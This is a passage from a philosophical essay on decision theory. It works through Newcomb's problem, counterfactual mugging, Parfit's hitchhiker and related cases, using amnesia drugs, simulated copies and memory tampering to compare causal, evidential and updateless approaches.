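| Predictor foresees the toss | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | $500,500 |
| Predictor punishes randomizing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | $500 |

The difference is largest under Nozick's rule. Someone who takes one box with probability 0.999 can expect $999,001 in the amnesia version, but only $1 from Nozick's predictor. One could reply that the rule is arbitrary, and Neal compares it to withholding the million from anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. A defender of the rule could say that a predictor who can't foresee a coin toss needs some way to discourage players from randomizing, which would make its predictions less accurate.

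More rehearsals would not reproduce Nozick's rule exactly. Suppose the experimenter rehearses Ana 1,000 times and fills the box only if she takes one box every time. With p = 0.999, she would still get the million in about 37% of cases. For any fixed number of rehearsals, the probability that he fills the box is a polynomial in p, so it changes smoothly. Under Nozick's rule, that probability jumps from 0 to 1 when p reaches 1.

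*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies which problems of this kind can be recast with copies of the agent. An exact translation is possible only if the predictor's response to p is a polynomial of a particular form. If the response is continuous, copies can approximate it as closely as we like. In some problems where the response jumps, no reasonable account of the agent's beliefs about which copy she is makes CDT always compatible with the best policy.

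If the predictor foresees the toss, the average payoff is the same as with the drug, but nobody ever leaves with $0 or $1,001,000. This matters to a player who doesn't value every dollar equally. Suppose Ana needs $1,001,000 for an operation and any smaller sum is useless to her. In the amnesia version she should toss a fair coin at each entry, which gives her a 25% chance of the operation. Against the predictor that foresees the toss, she has no chance. The drug is a full substitute only for a predictor that fills the box with probability p, because then every outcome has the same probability in both problems.

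Even a perfect match in the payoffs might not make the amnesia version equivalent to Newcomb's problem. Suppose Ana can see $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other, and a bomb will destroy the million if she tries to take both. Her average is once again $999,000p + $1,000, but the choice is easy. Newcomb's problem is difficult because Ana's choice is connected with the contents of the box but does not causally affect them. In the amnesia version, her first choice does affect them.

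Someone who judges only policies can accept this and still call the problems equivalent. On this view, Ana should choose the best policy, and both problems offer her the same policies with the same results. The drug is then a useful way to work out the answer without any talk of influencing the past, and forum writers have tried the same translation on other predictor problems, including one about a stranded hitchhiker. But two-boxers already agree that it pays to be the kind of person who takes one box, and some would gladly turn themselves into one-boxers before the prediction. They deny that this determines what Ana should do once the predictor has filled the box. They can consistently take one box in the amnesia version and both boxes in Newcomb's, so the amnesia version gives them no reason to abandon CDT.

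### Might you be the simulation?

A one-boxer can try to close this gap by arguing that the ordinary Newcomb player also doesn't know whether her choice comes too late. Aaronson reasons that you could base your decision on anything in your mind. For example, you might think of a summer camp, a counsellor's name and a candy bar, count 27 letters, and take one box because the number is odd. To forecast this, the predictor would have to follow all those thoughts. He calls the task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it can predict everything else about you too. He concludes that a reliable predictor must be running a copy of you, and that you can't tell whether you are the copy. If you are, your choice decides what goes into the box "in an ordinary, causal way", as he later put it in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013).

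The calculation is the same as with the drug, except that the simulation replaces the first entry. Cooper et al. and Neal both give the player a credence of 1/2 that she is simulated and find that CDT favours taking one box by $499,500.

The predictor doesn't have to simulate every player. Cooper and colleagues describe one that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a fair coin, then simulates the player if the coin lands tails and randomly decides whether to fill the box if it lands heads. The player is in Sleeping Beauty's position, since she chooses once after heads and twice after tails. A halfer's credence that she is the simulation is 1/4, and a thirder's is 1/3. Under CDT, both should take one box, because any credence above 1/1,001 is enough.

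Halfers and thirders who use CDT choose differently only when the predictor simulates very few players. If it simulates each player with probability r and otherwise guesses, always taking one box is the better policy when r is above 0.1%, which is also when a thirder takes one box. A halfer takes one box only when r is above about 0.2%, because her credence that she is the simulation is only r/2. As with Sleeping Beauty's bets, she gives too little weight to the branch in which she chooses twice.

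### When the simulation argument fails

The argument fails if the predictor doesn't simulate anyone. jack raises this objection with a predictor who has found that 94% of men make one choice and 94% of women make the other, but who doesn't tell the player which sex makes which choice. For EDT this is still a Newcomb problem, in which taking one box has an expected value of $940,000 and taking both has an expected value of $61,000. But the prediction is based only on a statistic about men and women, so the player has little reason to suspect that she is a simulation.

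Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with a prediction even if it isn't a simulation, because behaving as the agent does may be what matters. This is plausible for a detailed model that steps through her reasons and would give a different result if she reasoned differently, but much less plausible for a table of averages, which would stay the same if she alone changed her mind. Neal recommends taking both boxes when the predictor sorts people into categories.

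An accurate predictor may not have to simulate the player. Wolfgang, a reader of Aaronson's post, objected that the predictor needs to forecast only one choice, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that the choice could depend on any feeling or memory, so anyone who can predict it can also predict the player's other choices. This applies to a player who is determined to be hard to predict, but most players may decide in a simpler way. Wolfgang added that if the simulation argument became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it. The predictor could then easily predict those players without simulating them, which would remove their reason for taking one box.

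Neal limits the claim to predictors that are almost never wrong. He argues that a predictor would have to simulate thoughts in detail to be right 99.99% of the time, because some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks. He assumes such a simulation would be conscious. If it weren't, Ana could tell from her own experience that she was the real player, and he would treat the simulation like any other statistical forecast.

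The argument also changes the problem it is meant to solve. The predictor tells Ana that it has already filled the box or left it empty, but this is false if she is the simulation. The predictor could avoid lying by telling her that she is either the real player or a simulation of her. But then she would no longer know that her choice comes too late to matter, and two-boxers rely on her knowing this. Neal allows that somebody might refuse to call this a Newcomb problem, but he thinks a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor would then be impossible.

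Finally, the simulated player has to care about what the real one earns. The simulated player will never spend the money, and the predictor will presumably switch her off once she has chosen. If a player who doesn't know which she is would not care about the real player's earnings if simulated, her choice matters to her only if she is real, so she should decide as though she were. Neal notes that the usual disagreement then returns: EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both. A player who wanted simulated dollars for her own use would have a positive reason to take both.

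Aaronson answers that the problem assumes the goal is to maximize the real player's earnings. Neal finds it bizarre that a simulated player would be indifferent to the real one, since she has nearly the same thoughts and can never be sure that she isn't the real player. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her exact present self would have no reason to care about her own future either. A selfish simulated player could reply that her future self will remember being her and carry on her life, whereas the real player branched off before the simulation began. The drug version avoids this dispute because the woman who makes the first choice is the same person who later takes the money home.

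## Counterfactual mugging when the coin toss is erased

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts a choice that Ana goes on to make, but in counterfactual mugging it forecasts what she would do if a coin landed the other way. Vladimir Nesov introduced the case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks Ana for $100. After heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid after tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor, which Ana knows is honest, explains all this and asks for the money. She had never heard of the arrangement, so she couldn't bind herself in advance, and she will never meet the predictor again.

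Before the toss, the ex ante value of a policy of paying is

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once Ana knows that the coin landed tails, paying simply loses her $100. CDT tells her to refuse, because paying brings about nothing good. EDT does too, although it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Paying would be evidence that she would have received $10,000 after heads, but she knows that the coin didn't land heads.

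This conflict arises even if the predictor isn't very good. If it is right with probability R about payers and refusers alike, paying is the better policy whenever R is above 0.505. The conflict can also arise when the coin is strongly biased towards tails, since paying is the better policy as long as the probability of heads is above 1/101.

When Ana bet on the forgotten coin, the best policy differed from the best act because she was going to lose her memory of the toss. In Nesov's case her memory is perfect, and the two differ because her payoff after heads depends on what she would do after tails.

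### What the request gives away

Suppose somebody erases Ana's memory of the coin toss result, but she still knows the rules. Whether this changes her answer depends on when the predictor asks.

In one version, the predictor asks the agent whether she agrees to pay $100 if the coin landed tails, and it words the question the same way after either result. If she agrees, it collects $100 after tails and gives her $10,000 after heads. The question tells her nothing about the coin, so her credence in heads is 1/2 and she values agreeing at $4,950. Choosing act by act now gives the same answer as choosing the best policy. Under both CDT and EDT, she should agree, because the payment after heads depends on her actual answer rather than a prediction of it.

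In the other version, the predictor asks only after tails, as in Nesov's original. Ana has forgotten the result but knows this rule, so when the predictor asks, her credence in tails rises to 1. She is then in the same position as before the erasure.

There are also cases in between. Let a be the probability that the predictor asks her after heads. If it doesn't ask, it relies on a forecast. Once it has asked, her credence in heads is a/(1 + a), and agreeing is worth (10,000a − 100)/(1 + a) dollars:

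| Chance that the predictor asks after heads (a) | Credence in heads after a request | Value of agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +$4,950 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | +$818 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | $0 |
| 0 | 0 | −$100 |

The ex ante value of agreeing is $4,950 in every row if the forecasts are accurate. A wipe therefore changes Ana's answer only if it also removes enough of what she can infer from the request. With these payoffs, a doubt of slightly more than 1% is enough. For example, she should agree if she has a credence of 0.02 that the predictor always asks after heads and a credence of 0.98 that it never does.

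CDT recommends agreeing only if her answer after heads affects whether she is paid. Suppose the predictor asks her whichever way the coin lands, but after heads it ignores her answer and decides whether to pay her based on a forecast it has already made. Under CDT, agreeing then has no effect after heads and costs $100 after tails, so its value is −$50. Under EDT, agreeing is still worth $4,950, because it is evidence that the predictor forecast she would agree. Erasing the toss has made the case similar to Newcomb's problem, where CDT and EDT also disagree.

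The simulation argument can make CDT favour paying even without a wipe. Suppose that after heads, the predictor forecasts Ana's choice by simulating her and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails. Ana would then hear "tails" after either result, so she can't infer the result from hearing it. If she can't tell whether she is the simulation, her credence in heads is 1/2 and paying is again worth $4,950. This requires the simulated Ana to care about the real Ana's money, as in Newcomb's problem. It also requires the predictor to lie to the simulation, although Nesov stipulates that the predictor is honest.

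### Updateless choice as pretended forgetting

Defenders of updateless choice think that Ana should pay even if she remembers the result of the toss. On their view, she should follow the policy she would have wanted to commit to from a standpoint that leaves out some of what she now knows. If that standpoint includes the rules but not the result, the policy is to pay, so she acts as if she had forgotten the result.

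The comparison with forgetting is inexact, because an updateless agent can still use what it observes. It ignores the result of the toss when comparing policies, but the policy it chooses can assign different actions to heads and tails. Someone who has forgotten the result must do the same thing in both cases. In the bet on the forgotten coin, an updateless agent that remembered the toss would average $3.50, as Ana would with a note.

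It is hard to say what the standpoint should leave out. Ana learned the rules and the result in the same conversation, so she never knew one without the other. She has to imagine a state of knowledge that nobody has ever been in. If she instead went back to an earlier state of mind, she would have to decide how far back to go, and she might not want to be bound by what she believed as a child.

Nesov's readers raised a version of this problem straight away, when one of them imagined a rival predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who *would have refused* the first one. Suppose Ana will meet the rival with probability p and otherwise meet Nesov's predictor. A policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. One reply was that Nesov's predictor has turned up, while the rival is still very unlikely to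 exist. But this reply relies on something Ana learned after the point from which she is supposed to choose. If she may take the predictor's arrival into account, she needs a reason for ignoring the result of the coin toss.

A better reply is to compare the prior probabilities of the two predictors. A predictor that rewards refusers is no more likely in advance than one that rewards payers, so the rivals may roughly cancel out, leaving Nesov's predictor to determine what Ana should do. This reply is consistent, but the recommendation then depends on Ana's prior credences about strange beings, for which she has very little evidence.

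### Leong's erasure approach

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Chris_Leong, 2019) proposes a reason for leaving information out. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, a perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if it predicts that Ana will take just that box on seeing the money there. Ana sees the money, so she will take just that box, since otherwise the predictor would have left it empty. Only one choice is consistent with the description, so it makes little sense to ask which choice she should make.

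Leong's solution is to erase information until more than one consistent story remains. If we erase what Ana is going to decide, we must also erase the fact that the box is full, because the second fact gives away the first. Two kinds of agent are then possible:

- One who takes only the million-dollar box when it is full sees $1,000,000 and leaves with it.
- One who would take both boxes sees an empty box and leaves with $1,000.

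The first does better, so Leong endorses taking one box. In this case the theorist forgets, in order to state the problem properly, and Ana receives no drug.

CDT instead holds the past fixed, so evaluating one-boxing can mean imagining that someone who has been a two-boxer all along suddenly takes one box. Chris_Leong considers this story inconsistent, though often a harmless shortcut. It causes problems when the past includes a prediction, because a different decision would have required a different person and therefore a different prediction.

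Erasing too much also causes problems. Suppose that after taking one box, Ana may choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and after taking both she may choose between nothing and $10,000,000. If we erase everything about how she decides, including her preference for more money over less, we can no longer say what taking both boxes is worth, because some agents who take both will then choose nothing. To avoid this, Leong compares whole policies that cover all three decisions. The best policy is to take both boxes and then choose the $10,000,000.

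This approach doesn't settle counterfactual mugging. After tails, paying and refusing are both consistent with everything Ana knows, including the toss. If we should erase only as much as we need to get two consistent stories, we shouldn't erase the toss, and she should refuse. Anyone who thinks she should pay needs another reason for erasing it. A more general complaint is that "erase the right information" leaves so much open that it only restates the original problem. Leong accepts that the work is informal and leaves open when suitable erasures exist.

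### Why should Ana ignore what she knows?

The main objection to paying is that Ana knows the coin landed tails, so she will lose $100 and nobody will be better off. Someone who is certain what each option pays should surely take the one that pays most. Nesov also stipulates that if the world does split into many physical branches, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them, so Ana can't justify paying by saying that it helps another Ana who really exists.

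One of Nesov's readers replied that Ana should want to be the sort of person who pays. If the predictor had instead told her that the coin landed heads and that she missed out on $10,000 because she is someone who refuses, she would wish she were someone who pays. The reader concluded that anyone who wants to be a person who does X when Y happens should do X when Y happens. But Ana wants to be someone who pays only while heads is still possible. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box shows her that she was a one-boxer all along, which is good news. After tails, it is also good news for her to discover that she was a refuser, because she keeps her $100.

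Another reader tried a more familiar setting. A lottery company comes to your house with the last two tickets, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you for $100, and it loses. Two readers thought you should pay him back. Paying feels natural here, but partly for reasons that Nesov excluded. You want to keep the friendship, and you want Bob to do the same again. Bob would also presumably have given you the prize without first working out whether you would have repaid him for a losing ticket.

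A stronger reply is based on consistency over time. If someone offered today to turn Ana into a person who will pay tomorrow, she should accept by ordinary expected-value reasoning. So if her decision theory implies that she should refuse to pay tomorrow, it also implies that she should replace it today. Opponents of paying can agree that this supports paying in future cases, but Ana's coin has already landed, and she never had the chance to accept such an offer. Defenders answer that we should prefer a general method for making decisions that we wouldn't want to replace. That makes a policy of paying attractive, but it doesn't show that a person who lacks the policy makes a mistake by keeping her $100.

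She might also pay because she cares about what would have happened to her after heads, but someone who doesn't care about this seems perfectly coherent. *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates two kinds of case. In some predictor problems, an agent that reasons from an earlier standpoint does better in the situation it is actually in. In counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, and its size depends on the agent's initial credences. The post suggests handling the two kinds of case by different methods, with firm guarantees for the first and weaker ones for the second. A reader objected that the gains go to other possible selves in both. This reader argued that counterfactual mugging differs because Ana would be in her situation after tails whatever she chose, whereas in the other cases a different choice would have made the agent's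 situation impossible.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Two forum writers independently devised a case in which refusing to pay is costly however the coin lands, and *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* restates it. After either result, the predictor tells Ana how the coin landed and asks her for $100. It then pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

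| Ana's policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateless agent always pays and gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands. The case is a Prisoner's Dilemma between the Ana who sees heads and the Ana who sees tails. Each is $100 better off refusing, whatever the other would do, so CDT recommends refusing and she gets nothing. She can't dismiss this loss as counterfactual, because she bears it in the branch that actually happened.

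This seems to refute the rule that one should consider only possibilities consistent with what one knows, but it gives less support to paying in Nesov's original case. A critic pointed out that Ana can pay here for entirely selfish reasons. If she thinks she would choose the same way after heads and tails, paying now is evidence that she will actually receive $10,000, so she should pay according to EDT. Her choice only has to raise by more than 1% the probability that she would pay on the other branch. In the original case, paying is no evidence that she will receive anything.

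The critic's opponent suggested charging $200 after tails, so that the two choices would no longer be identical. This probably doesn't help much. Conitzer's white and black rooms also looked different to Sleeping Beauty, yet her choice in one was good evidence of her choice in the other. Ana has no obvious reason to pay $100 for $10,000 but refuse to pay $200.

The refined version replaces the reward with a punishment. The predictor forecasts what Ana would have done if the coin had landed the other way and seals the forecast in an envelope. It then asks her for $1. If it forecast that she wouldn't have paid, it does her $1,000,000 worth of damage. Someone who always pays loses $1, and someone who never pays loses $1,000,000, whichever way the coin lands. One reader still refused, arguing that his other self didn't exist, so nobody could suffer for the refusal. Another replied that the predictor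 would have foreseen his other self reasoning the same way, and would punish the real him for it.

A problem with this change is that paying under a threat may encourage people to make threats. The post addresses this by stipulating that nobody will find out and that the predictor will never do it again. Another reader asked why the case should persuade defenders of CDT, who already admit that they lose money to predictors. It probably shouldn't, if they are content to say that the predictor punishes rational people. The case is harder to dismiss for those who refused to pay Nesov's predictor only because the real world was the one that mattered.

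The post responds to a more radical claim by Scott Garrabrant, whom it quotes. He holds that the usual arguments for maximizing expected utility assume that after an observation, you stop caring about worlds where you would have observed something else. He thinks this assumption is wrong, and that expected utility theory is therefore wrong too. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma doesn't establish this, since an agent who cares only about the actual world can still gain by paying.

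### Unpredictable agents and mathematical coins

Critics have also questioned how often updateless choice would be useful. It helps only if others can forecast what Ana would do in situations that never arise, which takes a lot of effort. She could make forecasting even harder by basing her decision on a random event or an obscure detail of her past. If she could get the predictor to expect payment and then refuse, her average gain would be $5,000. This is only $50 more than she would get by honestly paying, so she has little reason to try to deceive a predictor that might catch her. The criticism is more serious where nobody can forecast her better than chance, since paying then has no advantage.

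Another problem arises if the predictor replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of pi is odd. Ana can assign a probability of 1/2 to each answer before she works it out, but a calculation would show that one answer was never possible. An updateless agent must decide how much mathematics to leave out of its standpoint. If it leaves out too little, it already knows the answer and refuses, but if it leaves out too much, it can't understand the offer. *Two Types of Updatelessness* finds no clear line between too little and too much, and raises the possibility that fully updateless choice can't be combined with uncertainty about mathematics.

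One of its readers imagined a predictor that says it would have paid $100 if the second prime number were 4, and now asks for $1. Paying might be a good policy if the predictor picked its statements by a fair process, one as likely to produce true statements as false ones, even though paying looks foolish when the second prime number is obviously 3. Ana then has to know how the predictor chose the statement, just as she had to know when it makes its requests.

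Another reader tried to make the case precise with a program that pays or refuses according to what it can prove. The program can find only short proofs. The predictor can find proofs long enough to forecast the program, but proving how the "coin" landed takes a longer proof still. The program pays, but for the poor reason that it never works out what refusing would lead to. It can't rule out that the predictor can prove the coin landed heads. In that case, "if the coin landed tails, the program pays" would count as true simply because its first half is false, and the predictor would reward every program, including those that refuse. The post's author thought an agent could learn from experience which calculations are hard, and so might avoid this problem.

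Erasure is also less effective for mathematical coins. If somebody wipes Ana's memory of a digit of pi, she can calculate it again, whereas she can't recover the result of a coin toss by thinking.

### An alien, an arm and a wiped memory

A forum version of the case includes an actual memory wipe. A predictor kidnaps Ana and an alien from a distant planet, and a coin toss determines which of them chooses. The chooser can let the other die and go home unharmed, or give up an arm so that both go home. Either way, the predictor wipes the memories of everyone who returns. The toss makes Ana the chooser. She knows nothing about the alien's values or what it would have chosen.

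The wipe removes many of the usual reasons for sacrifice. Nobody will praise or blame Ana, the alien can't repay her, and she won't feel guilty. But the wipe doesn't bring the alien back to life or restore her arm. If she cares about the alien's life for its own sake, she has the same reason to save it as before. She would lose a reason to save it only if she mainly wanted to avoid regret. The wipe comes after the choice, so it doesn't affect what she knows about the coin when she chooses.

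Suppose Ana cares only about herself. Let A be how bad it is for her to lose an arm and D how bad it is to die. Before the toss, her expected losses are:

| | Alien would give up a limb | Alien would let Ana die |
|---|---|---|
| Ana would give up an arm | A/2 | A/2 + D/2 |
| Ana would let the alien die | 0 | D/2 |

If both would choose alike, her expected loss is A/2 if they would sacrifice and D/2 if they wouldn't, so sacrifice is better ex ante whenever death is worse than losing an arm. If their choices are unconnected, letting the alien die is better for her by A/2, whatever it would do. Between these extremes, sacrifice is the better policy if her willingness to sacrifice raises the probability that the alien would too by more than A/D. If death is ten times as bad as losing an arm, the increase must be more than 10 percentage points. She has little reason to expect such a strong connection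 with a creature she knows nothing about.

Erasing the memory of the toss before the choice wouldn't give Ana a selfish reason to make the sacrifice, although it did give a reason to pay when the predictor asked for money on both branches. Suppose Ana and the alien each had to leave instructions without knowing whom the coin had picked. Ana's instructions could lead to the loss of her arm, but only the alien's could save her life. A selfish calculation would favour sacrifice only if her instructions were somehow linked to the alien's.

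Readers of the original post made the same objection, that the case wasn't a counterfactual mugging unless the predictor also told Ana that the alien would have decided exactly as she does. Otherwise, no part of the outcome depends on what she would have done if the coin had picked the alien. One reader asked why the story needed a predictor, since it predicts nobody's choice and any honest kidnapper could fill the role. The post had already conceded that its reading of counterfactual mugging was mistaken, and that the case was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the coin forces one player to cooperate. To make the outcome depend on a counterfactual choice, another reader replaced the alien with the Ana who would have seen the other side of the coin, and had the predictor work out what she would have chosen.

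## The forgotten rescue: being told that one's memory was erased

In the alien story, Ana's memory was wiped after her choice. A wipe can also come before the choice and erase her memory of the event that somebody now wants her to pay for. The original version of this problem, in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), has no wipe. Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He promises the only other driver a great reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they get there. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He knows he won't pay, because once he is home, paying will be worse for him. The driver can tell, and leaves him there.

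Parfit argues that the traveller can't simply decide to pay, even though the decision would save him, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. If he can make the decision, he must already believe that he sometimes acts against his own interests. On the self-interest theory Parfit is examining, the traveller should make himself trustworthy if he can, although keeping the promise would still be irrational.

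In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the driver wants $1,000, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. If the driver is equally accurate about payers and refusers, a payer's expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while a refuser's is $990,000. Yet a hitchhiker who follows CDT or EDT keeps her money once she is in town. Paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened, and it gives her no new evidence that she is safe, because she already knows she is.

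The paper defends paying, partly on the ground that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to pay if they could. The same argument appears in discussions of counterfactual mugging, but it is easier to accept here because the hitchhiker who pays has received something for her money.

### Two rounds at a cash machine

A forum writer replaced the driver's forecast with an amnesia drug. An experimenter puts Ana in front of a cash machine, gives her the drug and asks for $100. If she refuses, he drives her to the desert and leaves her there. If she pays, he puts the money back in her account, gives her the drug again and asks a second time. This time she goes home whether or not she pays, but if she pays, he keeps the money. She knows the rules but can't tell which round she is in.

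If she pays with probability p each time, the ex ante value in dollars is

−1,000,000(1 − p) − 100p²

This is highest at p = 1, where she loses $100. CDT also tells her to pay. If she expects always to pay, she faces both rounds and gives each a credence of 1/2. Paying in the first round keeps her out of the desert but leads to a $100 payment later, and paying in the second just costs $100. The advantage of paying is therefore

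0.5 × $999,900 − 0.5 × $100 = $499,900

The drug hides the fact that made refusing attractive, which is that she is already safe.

A plain threat to leave her in the desert unless she pays $100 would have the same best policy, but the results would differ if she decided by tossing a fair coin. She ends up in the desert half the time in both cases. Under the threat, she pays the other half of the time, while with the drug she pays a quarter of the time and goes home with her money the remaining quarter. The drug's results are the same as those of a driver who rescues each person with the probability that that person would pay.

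### A stranger asks for $100

We can instead construct an example that keeps the forecast but erases the memory of the rescue. Ana is in town and has no memory of being in the desert. A stranger tells her that he found her dying there last week, foresaw that she would pay him $100 if he asked, drove her home and wiped her memory of the episode. He now asks for the money.

| | His claim is true | His claim is false |
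|---|---|---|
| Ana pays | −$100 | −$100 |
| Ana refuses | $0 | $0 |

If Ana cares only about her money and her life, she doesn't need to decide whether to believe him. She is safe either way, so if she chooses act by act, she will refuse under both CDT and EDT, and would do so even if she remembered the rescue clearly.

The policy calculation is different. Suppose that over her lifetime Ana has a probability of 0.001 of needing such a rescuer, who never misjudges anyone and saves only people who would pay. Her life is worth $1,000,000 to her, and n other people will tell her the same story falsely. Compared with refusing everyone, paying everyone is worth

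0.001 × $999,900 − $100n = $999.90 − $100n

So it is the better policy only if n is below about 10. An agent whose memory nobody can alter could pay true rescuers and turn the rest away:

| False claimants (n) | Pay everyone | Pay only remembered rescuers | Value of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $999.90 | $999.90 | $0 |
| 5 | $499.90 | $999.90 | $500.00 |
| 9 | $99.90 | $999.90 | $900.00 |
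| 20 | −$1,000.10 | $999.90 | $999.90 |

The last column compares the agent who remembers with the best Ana can do without the memory. With 20 false claimants, her best policy is to refuse everyone, which is worth nothing. The memory has this value only for someone who would pay a rescuer she remembered. An agent who chooses act by act would refuse even then, and the rescuer would foresee this and leave her in the desert.

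The limit on n restricts how improbable the stranger's claim can be. If n is 10, a payer can expect about one true claim for every 10,000 false ones, the same ratio as $100 to $1,000,000. A driver who was right 99% of the time would lower the limit only to about 9.8.

A larger problem is that n may depend on the policy. If people learn that Ana pays, more of them will claim to have saved her, and a fraud who could read faces as well as the rescuer could also pick out people who pay. The story also suits liars better than rescuers, because a liar needs the wipe to explain why she doesn't recognise him, while a real rescuer could collect his $100 more easily if he left her memory alone. If real rescuers hardly ever erase memories, the 0.001 should be much smaller. With a probability of 0.0001, Ana should refuse if she expects even one false claimant.

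The rescuer also has to predict whether people will pay him when they don't remember being rescued. Many would gladly pay a driver they remembered but would send away a stranger with this story. If he erases the memory of everyone he saves before collecting payment, those people die in the desert despite their honesty.

If Ana is a refuser and the rescuer makes no mistakes, she can be certain that every claimant is lying, because a true rescuer would have left her to die. She will be right each time, but this is poor evidence that refusing is a good policy, because the refusers who needed rescuing did not survive to report their results.

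Someone who pays Parfit's driver because she owes him her life has a weaker reason to pay the stranger. If he did rescue her, her willingness to pay saved her. If he didn't, paying gets her nothing, as with paying Nesov's predictor after the coin lands tails. Then the only justification for paying is that the same policy would have saved her in a situation that never arose. Defenders of updateless choice accept that justification, but others may want to know how likely it is that she was ever in the desert.

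### When suspected tampering changes a choice

Suspected tampering changes which act is best only if the best act when Ana's memory has been altered differs from the best act when it hasn't. Let q be her credence that somebody altered her memory. Let a be how much better it is to do X than Y if they did, and u how much better if they didn't. As long as her choice has no bearing on whether the tampering happened, X is the better act when

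qa + (1 − q)u > 0

If a and u have the same sign, q doesn't affect the choice. Paying the stranger is $100 worse in both cases, so Ana can ignore the question of tampering.

She can't ignore it if she has to take a pill every evening and doesn't remember taking tonight's. Suppose missing a dose is as bad for her as losing $200 and taking two is as bad as losing $1,000. If her memory is intact, taking the pill is $200 better than not taking it. If something erased her memory of an earlier dose, taking it is $1,000 worse. She should take it only if q is below 1/6. The drug from the clinic erased one event in four. If there was an even chance beforehand that she had taken the pill, q is 0.2, so she should skip the pill even though she probably hasn't taken it.

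Whether tampering matters can depend on what Ana cares about. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a forum post, suggests that evolution, like the driver, selected for people who pay their rescuers, and that those people experience paying as a moral duty. The post treats them as selfish people with a better way of making decisions. One reader preferred the simpler explanation that evolution made us dislike breaking promises and made us bad at lying. Someone who minds breaking a promise more than losing the money can decide to pay the driver by ordinary expected-value reasoning.

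The two explanations predict the same behaviour in Parfit's desert, but they can predict different behaviour when Ana has forgotten the rescue. Suppose the stranger also says that Ana promised to pay, and suppose that breaking a promise would be as bad for her as losing $5,000. If that is her only reason for paying, she should pay when her credence in his story is above 2%. A selfish person following the best policy should pay when it is above about 1 in 10,000, so at a credence of 1% the selfish person pays but the honourable one doesn't.

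The reader's explanation seems closer to how people behave, since most of us would ask the stranger for proof. But it doesn't settle what somebody without a conscience should do, which is the question behind the dispute over whether to evaluate acts or policies.

### Doubting the memory that caused the doubt

Ana's estimate of n and her belief that anyone can erase memories both depend on her memory. Suppose she believes it because she remembers a news report about a man in her town who erases people's memories and plants false ones. If the report is true, he may have planted her memory of it, so she seems to lose her reason for suspecting him. But if she stops suspecting him, she has no reason to distrust her memory of the report, so she should suspect him again.

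Elga (2025) argues in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* that this kind of circle is an illusion. In his example, you swallow a pill from a bottle that you think contains aspirin, then read the label, which seems to say that the pills are Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you took Labelscramble, you can't trust what you read, but if you didn't, you can trust the label, which says that you did.

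The way out is to treat as your evidence the fact that the label *looks* this way to you, and not what it says. You can then ask how likely that appearance was under each explanation. Elga shows that the answer depends on the details:

- Suppose you were certain that the bottle was correctly labelled and that nothing except Labelscramble could affect your reading. You could then never seem to see this label without having taken the drug, so your credence that you took it should be 1.
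- Suppose you also took seriously many other explanations, such as a mislabelled bottle or failing eyesight, all about equally likely to begin with and equally likely to produce this appearance. You should then be confident that something is wrong, but with k explanations, each gets a credence of only about 1/k.
- Suppose mislabelled bottles always carry the label of a real drug, while Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters. The drug would almost never produce a readable label, so seeing one is strong evidence that you did *not* take it.

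Ana can treat her memory of the news report in the same way. Suppose that without this memory, her credence that such a man is at work in town would be 0.01. The probability that she would have the memory, true or planted, is 0.2 if he is at work there and 0.001 if he isn't, since she might still have dreamt the report or seen it in a film. By the forged-memory formula from Shangri-La, her credence in him should be 0.002/(0.002 + 0.00099), or about 0.67. She reaches that figure without assuming that the memory is true, so doubting the memory doesn't remove her reason for suspecting him.

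The stranger might back up his story with evidence, such as an exact description of the inside of Ana's house. That makes it more likely that he rescued her, but also that he is a burglar or has been talking to her friends. As with the many explanations of the label, she may end up sure that something odd is going on but still think the rescue is unlikely.

Elga's method works best when the doubt is narrow. For example, what you know about pill bottles doesn't depend on how you read this label. But Ana's figures of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.001 come from what she remembers about news reports, dreams and devices. If the man might have altered those memories too, she has reason to distrust the numbers she starts from.

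### When every memory is in doubt

The extreme case of this doubt is that you might be a Boltzmann brain, a conscious configuration of matter that forms by chance. Some theories that cosmologists take seriously imply a universe so large that random fluctuations keep producing duplicates of you with your apparent memories. If most beings in your state of mind are Boltzmann brains, you seem to have reason to think you are one. But if you are one, your memories of learning cosmology are random, and you lose your reason for believing in the large universe.

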